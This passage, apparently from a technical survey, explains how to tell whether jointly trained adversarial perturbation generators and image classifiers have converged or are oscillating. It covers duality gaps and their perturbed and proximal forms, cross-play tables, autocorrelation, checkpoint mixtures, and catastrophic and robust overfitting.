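Recent systems mostly use joint training to make a model more robust, often outside image classification. *ARTA* (2026) trains a generator against a time-series anomaly detector. The generator learns to perturb a small number of time points, and the two networks update in turn. The detector first trains alone for a few epochs to make training more stable. In the xy game, starting closer to equilibrium would make the cycle smaller but would not stop it, because alternating updates roughly preserve the distance from equilibrium.

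*Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) trains an image segmentation model, which assigns each pixel to a region, together with two attack networks that alter the style and shape of its input. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the gradient before it reaches the attack networks, so a single backward pass can train the segmentation model to lower the loss and the attack networks to raise it, without an inner loop of attack steps.

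This saves computation, but it amounts to a simultaneous update, which spirals outwards in the xy game. The segmentation model's loss on clean images may provide enough damping to prevent the spiral. The amount required depends on the weight given to the perturbed images. If that weight multiplies xy by c, the damping coefficient a must exceed ηc², so doubling the weight quadruples the damping required.

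## Tests that tell convergence from oscillation

An attack success rate that stays near 50% throughout joint training doesn't show that training has converged. The generator and classifier may both be improving at the same pace, or they may be oscillating too slightly for the curve to show it. One of them may be too weak to expose the other's faults.

Wang and Yu had the last of these problems when they updated both networks simultaneously. Their classifier tended to overpower the generator, which then seemed unable to improve, although training the generator alone for more steps did make it stronger. They therefore updated the generator five times on each batch before every classifier update. They also added a penalty to the classifier's loss that pushes the generator's gradient towards zero, so a small generator gradient is weak evidence of convergence in their set-up. *Robustness-via-Synthesis*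 (2021) likewise reports that training both networks with cross-entropy alone produces weaker perturbations.

A weak attack can cause oscillation as well as hide it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, note that the classifier's gradient on weak perturbations can point in the opposite direction to its gradient on the strongest ones. When this happens, an update that improves the classifier against the current attack makes it worse against the strongest one, and training can cycle.

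Loss curves are no more reliable than success curves. In *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020) trained a GAN on points arranged in a ring. Each of its two losses followed a similar pattern whether the GAN converged, diverged or collapsed to producing only part of the ring, and the average loss was much lower when it diverged than when it converged.

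### The duality gap

A more direct test is to measure how much each network could gain if the other stood still. For a generator g, a classifier c and a joint loss L that the generator raises and the classifier lowers, the duality gap is

gap(g, c) = max over g′ of L(g′, c) − min over c′ of L(g, c′)

Adding and subtracting the current loss splits it into two gains:

gap(g, c) = [max over g′ of L(g′, c) − L(g, c)] + [L(g, c) − min over c′ of L(g, c′)]

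The left bracket is the generator's largest possible gain and the right bracket is the classifier's. Neither can be negative, because each network could keep its current weights. The gap is therefore zero only at an equilibrium. L should include the loss on clean images, as in Wang and Yu's objective, because otherwise the classifier could gain by giving up accuracy on those images.

In the two-feature game from the previous section, the payoff is F(x, y) = xy, with x and y between −1 and 1. The generator's best reply to x is y′ = 1 or −1, whichever has the same sign as x, and it yields |x|. The classifier's best reply to y has the opposite sign and yields −|y|. The gap is therefore

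|x| − (−|y|) = |x| + |y|

The next table follows the two networks around half of a circle with radius 0.5. The attack success rate is (1 + xy)/2.

| x | y | Attack success | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 56% | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| −0.35 | 0.35 | 44% | 0.71 |

Over a full turn, the average payoff is zero and average success is 50%, as at equilibrium, but the gap never falls below 0.50. The contrast is greater on a smaller circle. With a radius of 0.1, success stays within a quarter of a percentage point of 50%, a difference that sampling error would hide. The gap stays between 0.10 and 0.14, so the two networks could together gain 5 to 7 percentage points of attack success by switching to their best replies.

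A gap that levels off above zero has other possible causes. If the game has no equilibrium between single networks, as in the example by Pinot and colleagues, every pair has a positive gap. In *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018) also found a flat, positive gap when a GAN trained on handwritten digits had settled into drawing only one digit, so the gap's level matters as well as its trend.

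### Estimating the gap by retraining copies

Nobody can compute the exact maximum and minimum for neural networks, so Grnarova and colleagues train copies of the two players instead. The procedure for a perturbation generator and a classifier would be as follows.

1. Before joint training starts, divide the images into a training set, a reply set and a scoring set. Joint training uses only the training set.
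2. At a checkpoint, compute L for the current generator and classifier on the scoring set.
3. Freeze the classifier, copy the generator and train the copy on the reply set for a fixed number of steps to raise L. The rise in L on the scoring set is the generator's gain.
4. Freeze the original generator, copy the classifier and train the copy on the reply set to lower L. The fall in L on the scoring set is the classifier's gain.
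5. Add the two gains, discard the copies and continue joint training from the checkpoint.

Suppose the current loss is 0.90. Retraining only the generator raises it to 1.50, and retraining only the classifier lowers it to 0.85. The estimated gap is 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65, and nearly all of it comes from the generator. This would match the case Wang and Yu describe, in which the classifier overpowers the generator, and the remedy is to train the generator more. Large gains from both networks would be more typical of cycling, so a log should record the two gains separately.

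Apart from sampling error, the estimate can only be too low, because a copy that stops training early has not found the best reply. In the xy game at x = 0.5 and y = 0, the true gap is 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, a copy of the generator moves y by 0.05 per step, so it gains only 0.125 after five steps and needs 20 steps to gain the full 0.5. A large estimate therefore proves that the networks are not at equilibrium, but a small one may only mean that the copies needed more training.

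Grnarova and colleagues tested how much the estimate depends on the number of steps the copies train for, using five GANs trained to reproduce eight clusters of points. For the two GANs that covered only one cluster, the estimate rose from 10.0 to 12.3 and from 10.8 to 13.7 as the number of steps increased from 500 to 2,000. For the three that covered all eight, it never exceeded 0.06. The five GANs ranked in the same order at every number of steps tested, so estimates are comparable if the copies always train for the same number of steps.

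The gap also tracked failures as they developed. In one GAN without regularisation, it was small and stable until about 40,000 training steps, then rose as the generator collapsed. Computing the gap on CIFAR-10, with copies trained for 150 steps, took about 27 seconds, compared with 120 seconds for the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones.

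These experiments all use GANs that generate data, mostly images, rather than perturbations. For GANs, Grnarova and colleagues prove that the gap is at least as large as a standard measure of the difference between real and generated data. In joint training, the generator has no target distribution to match. A gap of zero then means only that no generator of the same kind could do better against this classifier, but a search over each image's pixels might still succeed.

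### Copies that start on flat ground

A copy trained by gradient steps cannot leave a point where its gradient is zero, even if much better weights exist nearby. Suppose a generator has a single weight y and is trained to raise the loss y² − y⁴. At y = 0 the gradient is zero, so a copy that starts there never moves and its measured gain is zero. The best nearby weight is about 0.71, where the loss is 0.25. If the copy starts at 0.01 instead, with a step size of 0.1, it gets close to 0.71 in about 30 steps.

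The perturbed duality gap of Sidheekh and colleagues relies on this effect. They add a random number between −σ and σ to each weight of the copy before training it, and leave the frozen opponent unchanged. At a true equilibrium the copy should return to where it started, so the estimate stays near zero. At other flat points the copy usually moves away, and the estimate then includes the gain it would otherwise have missed.

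They compared the two estimates on mixtures of point clusters and on four image datasets, using several kinds of GAN. Both estimates settled near zero when training converged. When training diverged, the plain estimate often settled near zero too, but the perturbed one stayed positive. The same happened when the GANs trained on point clusters collapsed. This partly conflicts with Grnarova and colleagues, whose plain estimate ended between 1.2 and 13 for unstable GANs and at 0.14 or below for stable ones. Their plain estimate probably detected the instability because the copies in the unstable runs did not start at flat points.

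In the tests on the ring of points, the estimate rose with the size of the noise, σ, even for a converged GAN, though it rose more steeply for the failed ones. Setting σ to the standard deviation of the network's weights distinguished the converged GAN from the failed ones. The copies needed fewer than 200 training steps on that simple dataset, but the networks in a real attack may need many more.

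Noise does not help a copy stuck at a poor local maximum, because training returns it to the same place after a small change. In that case, training a new generator from random weights is a useful extra check. Since every reply gives a lower bound on the gain, one can try a plain copy, several noisy copies and a new network, choose the best on the reply set and then measure its gain on the scoring set.

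### The proximal duality gap

The ordinary gap treats the two networks equally, but in many uses one of them moves last. For example, attackers adapt to a classifier after a defender releases it. The defender needs a classifier that does well after attackers adapt, whether or not the generator used in training has stopped changing.

GANs can also reach useful solutions that are not Nash equilibria. In *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap*, Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan (2021) trained a GAN on CIFAR-10 until it produced good images, then continued to train only the generator. The generator's loss fell further only because the discriminator could not respond, and the images got worse. The drop in loss shows that the GAN was not at a Nash equilibrium when it produced good images.

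The proximal duality gap allows a limited response. In a GAN the discriminator responds. In Wang and Yu's objective the generator moves last, so the corresponding definitions would be

L_λ(g, c) = max over g̃ of [L(g̃, c) − λ‖g̃ − g‖²]

proximal gap(g, c) = max over g′ of L(g′, c) − min over c′ of L_λ(g, c′)

When the classifier tries new weights c′, the generator may move from g to g̃, with a penalty that grows with the distance and is scaled by λ. A very large λ effectively keeps the generator at g, which gives the ordinary gap. With λ = 0, the generator can move any distance without penalty. If the goal is a strong attack, as in the game of Bose and colleagues, the classifier moves last and the roles are reversed.

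For the xy game, the generator's best response to x′ is ỹ = y + x′/(2λ), which gives a value of x′y + x′²/(4λ). The classifier makes this as low as possible with x′ = −2λy, which gives −λy². For any λ up to 0.5, the proximal gap is therefore

|x| + λy²

At x = 0 and y = 0.5, the ordinary gap is 0.50 and the proximal gap with λ = 0.1 is 0.025. The low value is reasonable, because a classifier at x = 0 holds attack success to 50% whatever the generator does. But on the circle of radius 0.5, the proximal gap varies between 0.025 and about 0.5. A single low reading can come from a low point in a cycle, so this test needs several checkpoints.

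In its GAN form, the proximal gap tracked image quality more closely than the ordinary gap did. The table gives each gap's correlation with FID while Sidheekh and colleagues trained a Wasserstein GAN, a common GAN variant with a different loss. FID falls as images improve, so a useful gap should have a high positive correlation with it.

| Dataset | Ordinary gap | Proximal gap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.845 | 0.957 |
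| CIFAR-10 | 0.213 | 0.738 |
| CelebA (photographs of faces) | 0.263 | 0.699 |

The estimate hardly changed for λ between 0.01 and 1. When λ exceeded about 10 on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the estimate rose sharply and behaved like the ordinary gap. The main drawback is the amount of computation, because each step of one copy requires an inner search for the other network's response. The experiments used 20 steps for this search.

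### Cross-play tables

If a training run has saved its checkpoints, one can look for cycling without any retraining. A cross-play table tests every saved generator against every saved classifier, including pairs from different times. The next two tables use invented attack success rates in percent, with numbers for early, middle and late checkpoints. This is steady progress:

| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 |
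|---|---|---|---|
| **Generator 1** | 50 | 30 | 15 |
| **Generator 2** | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| **Generator 3** | 85 | 70 | 50 |

And this is cycling:

| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Generator 1** | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| **Generator 2** | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| **Generator 3** | 20 | 80 | 50 |

The success curve from training contains only the diagonal entries, which are all 50% in both tables. In the steady-progress table, each later classifier resists all the generators better and each later generator is stronger against all the classifiers, so average success rises from 32% for generator 1 to 68% for generator 3. In the cycling table, all three generators average 50%. Classifier 3 has learned to resist generator 2 but is more vulnerable to generator 1 than classifier 1 was.

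Comparing only neighbouring checkpoints would not have revealed the cycle, because in both tables each classifier resists the generator just before it and each generator beats the classifier just before it. Only the top right and bottom left cells distinguish the cycle from convergence. The table from *Machine vs Machine* in the previous section also suggests a cycle, since the second retraining undid the first.

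*Skill Rating for Generative Models* (Olsson, Bhupatiraju et al., 2018) built such a table from 20 generators and 20 discriminators saved during one GAN run on photographs of house numbers. The generators' average win rates followed a standard measure of image quality. Without the matches between checkpoints far apart in training, a chess-style rating system could still rank the generators, but the average win rate could not. Leaving out those matches is risky when looking for cycles, because they contain the evidence. A single rating per network also can't represent a cycle, and all three generators in the example above would get the same rating.

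Late opponents can also become poor evaluators. In a simple task where the generator became nearly perfect after 8,000 steps, Olsson and colleagues found that discriminators from then on no longer gave useful evaluations, while discriminators trained against ten past versions of their opponent still did. Similarly, if an early generator beats a late classifier in joint training, the classifier may have lost an old defence once, without any repeating cycle. With more checkpoints, a true cycle should produce high and low values that recur at regular distances from the diagonal.

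Testing 20 saved generators against 20 saved classifiers gives a table of 400 cells, but each generator's perturbations usually need computing only once. One of Jiang and colleagues' generators, however, takes the classifier's gradient as an input, so its perturbations must be recomputed for every classifier. With 1,000 images, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so small differences between cells could easily be noise. Counting only images that all the saved classifiers label correctly without an attack keeps changes in clean accuracy from affecting the comparison.

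The table cannot contain an attack that training never produced. Sidheekh and colleagues raise the same objection to estimating the duality gap from saved checkpoints, a shortcut that Grnarova and colleagues tried with ten checkpoints. Adding opponents from outside the training run helps. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) tested its jointly trained classifier against PGD and a single gradient step, and its learned attack against a PGD-trained classifier. On one of its datasets, the learned attack caused about as many errors as PGD, but the jointly trained classifier was slightly weaker than the PGD-trained one.

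### Recurring peaks and averaged networks

A cycle should also make the success curve resemble a delayed copy of itself. The autocorrelation at a delay of k checkpoints measures this resemblance:

r(k) = Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)(sₜ₊ₖ − s̄) / Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)²

Here sₜ is the success rate at checkpoint t and s̄ is its average. If the success rates are independent noise, about 95% of the autocorrelations r(k) lie between −0.14 and 0.14 for 200 checkpoints. A high peak at one delay that recurs at two or three times that delay is good evidence of a cycle.

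Evenly spaced checkpoints can hide an oscillation. With alternating updates in the xy game, success peaks about every 31 steps, so a log with one entry every 31 steps would show an almost flat line. Saving a few checkpoints at irregular intervals avoids this. Regular peaks can also come from a learning rate that goes up and down or from a fixed order of training images. If each peak is lower than the one before, the networks may be spiralling towards equilibrium.

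Comparing perturbations can reveal cycles that are not visible in the success rate. The test measures the cosine similarity between the current perturbations on a fixed set of images and those from k checkpoints earlier. If the similarity falls and then returns close to 1, the generator has returned to an earlier attack. In the xy game this happens after about 63 steps, twice the period of the success rate.

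Averaging over checkpoints provides another test, because a cycle goes around its equilibrium. Four checkpoints from the circle of radius 0.5, at (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5), (−0.5, 0) and (0, −0.5), each have a duality gap of 0.5. If each player instead chooses one of its four versions at random, x and y both average zero and the gap is zero. Grnarova and colleagues define the gap for such mixtures as well as for single networks. A mixture with a much smaller gap than the final pair of networks suggests that training is circling an equilibrium without reaching it. But the checkpoints have to cover a whole turn, because the first two alone average (0.25, 0.25) and their mixture still has a gap of 0.5.

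For neural networks, the mixture should choose among the saved classifiers' predictions, and the test attack has to train against the whole mixture. *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) uses a related idea during training, in which each player learns a best reply to an equal mix of its opponent's past versions. Using the mixed classifier afterwards means storing every past classifier, which the paper describes as impractical, so its training method uses an approximation. Averaging the saved classifiers' weights into one network needs far less storage but is a weaker test. The averaged network can do better just because averaging removes noise, or worse because the average of two good sets of weights may not be good.

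### False convergence against a weak attack

All of these tests can give a falsely reassuring result if their attack has the same weakness as the attack used in training. A clear example is adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step of fixed size. Training can look successful until accuracy under PGD suddenly collapses to almost zero while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply, sometimes above accuracy on clean images. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

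In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attribute this failure partly to the fixed step size used in training. The classifier learns to label images correctly at that distance from the original, but not at shorter distances. They tested one such classifier, trained with steps of 8/255, against FGSM steps of several sizes. Its accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. PGD takes smaller steps and can stop in the vulnerable region. Retraining an FGSM attack would not reveal the problem, because FGSM has no weights to retrain and always takes a step of the same size.

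Teymourian and colleagues also propose PertAlign as an early warning. It is the cosine similarity between the loss gradients at the image before and after the attack step. If the loss is nearly linear between the two points, the gradients point in nearly the same direction. In one CIFAR-10 run, PertAlign began to drop at batch 3,775, while accuracies under FGSM and PGD did not visibly separate until around batch 3,825. PertAlign adds almost no computation because training already produces nearly everything it needs. An older measure of gradient similarity dropped at the same batch but requires more computation.

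Their training method, SORA, takes smaller attack steps when the loss becomes less linear, and gives each pixel value a random share of the step. The table compares it with plain FGSM training and two earlier remedies, N-FGSM, which adds random noise, and AAER, which penalises perturbed images that have a lower loss than the originals. The figures are accuracies in percent at a budget of 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard combination of strong attacks, and PathMNIST is a set of medical images.

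| Training method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5 | 0.4 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| N-FGSM | 74.9 | 1.9 | 49.4 | 15.5 |
| AAER | 81.4 | 1.9 | 48.3 | 17.2 |
| SORA | 84.9 | 35.5 | 57.3 | 18.6 |

N-FGSM and AAER work nearly as well as SORA on ImageNet-100 but fail almost completely on PathMNIST, so a method that avoids catastrophic overfitting on one dataset still needs testing on others. SORA's adaptive step seems to matter most. Removing it lowered accuracy on PathMNIST under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%, whereas removing the random shares lowered it only to 45.4%.

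Teymourian and colleagues compute their training attacks from the classifier's gradients, not with a learned generator. A classifier can specialise against a learned generator too, as the CIFAR-10 classifiers in *Machine vs Machine* did. This kind of overfitting may be less sudden with a generator, because it changes the size and pattern of its perturbations from image to image. PertAlign might also work in joint training, since the clean and perturbed images both pass through the classifier at each update, but this would need testing.

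Robust overfitting can look like catastrophic overfitting on a plot, but it is a different problem. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained and tested classifiers against PGD. On CIFAR-10, the error rate on perturbed test images reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. Detecting robust overfitting therefore requires held-out images, whereas a stronger attack on the training images is enough to reveal catastrophic overfitting. The two can also occur separately. When Rice and colleagues reduced the FGSM step from 10/255 to 7/255, catastrophic overfitting disappeared, but the error rate on perturbed test images still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%.

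### Comparing the criteria

The cheap tests can run throughout joint training, and the expensive ones at a few checkpoints where the curves look settled.

| Criterion | What it detects | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation of the success curve | Regular swings in success | Almost none | Cycles too small or too fast for the log |
| Similarity to earlier perturbations | A generator returning to old attacks | One pass over a fixed set of images per checkpoint | Changes in the classifier alone |
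| Duality gap from retrained copies | A network that could still gain | Two short training runs per checkpoint | Copies that train too briefly or cannot move |
| Perturbed duality gap | Gains that a copy misses because its gradient is zero | About the same as the plain estimate | Low peaks, and a poor choice of noise size |
| Proximal duality gap | Whether a solution holds up when one network can respond | An inner search at each step of one copy | Single readings taken during a cycle |
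| Cross-play table | Forgetting and repeated weaknesses | One test per pair, with no training | Attacks that never arose during training |
| Mixture of checkpoints compared with the final pair | A cycle around an equilibrium | Storage, and an attack trained on the mixture | Checkpoints that cover only part of a cycle |
| PertAlign | The onset of catastrophic overfitting | Almost none with single-step attacks | Untested with learned generators |
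| Stronger outside attack | A classifier that resists only its training attack | Many gradient steps per image | Failures of the outside attack itself |
| Training attack on held-out images | Robust overfitting | One extra test per checkpoint | Weaknesses that the training attack cannot find |
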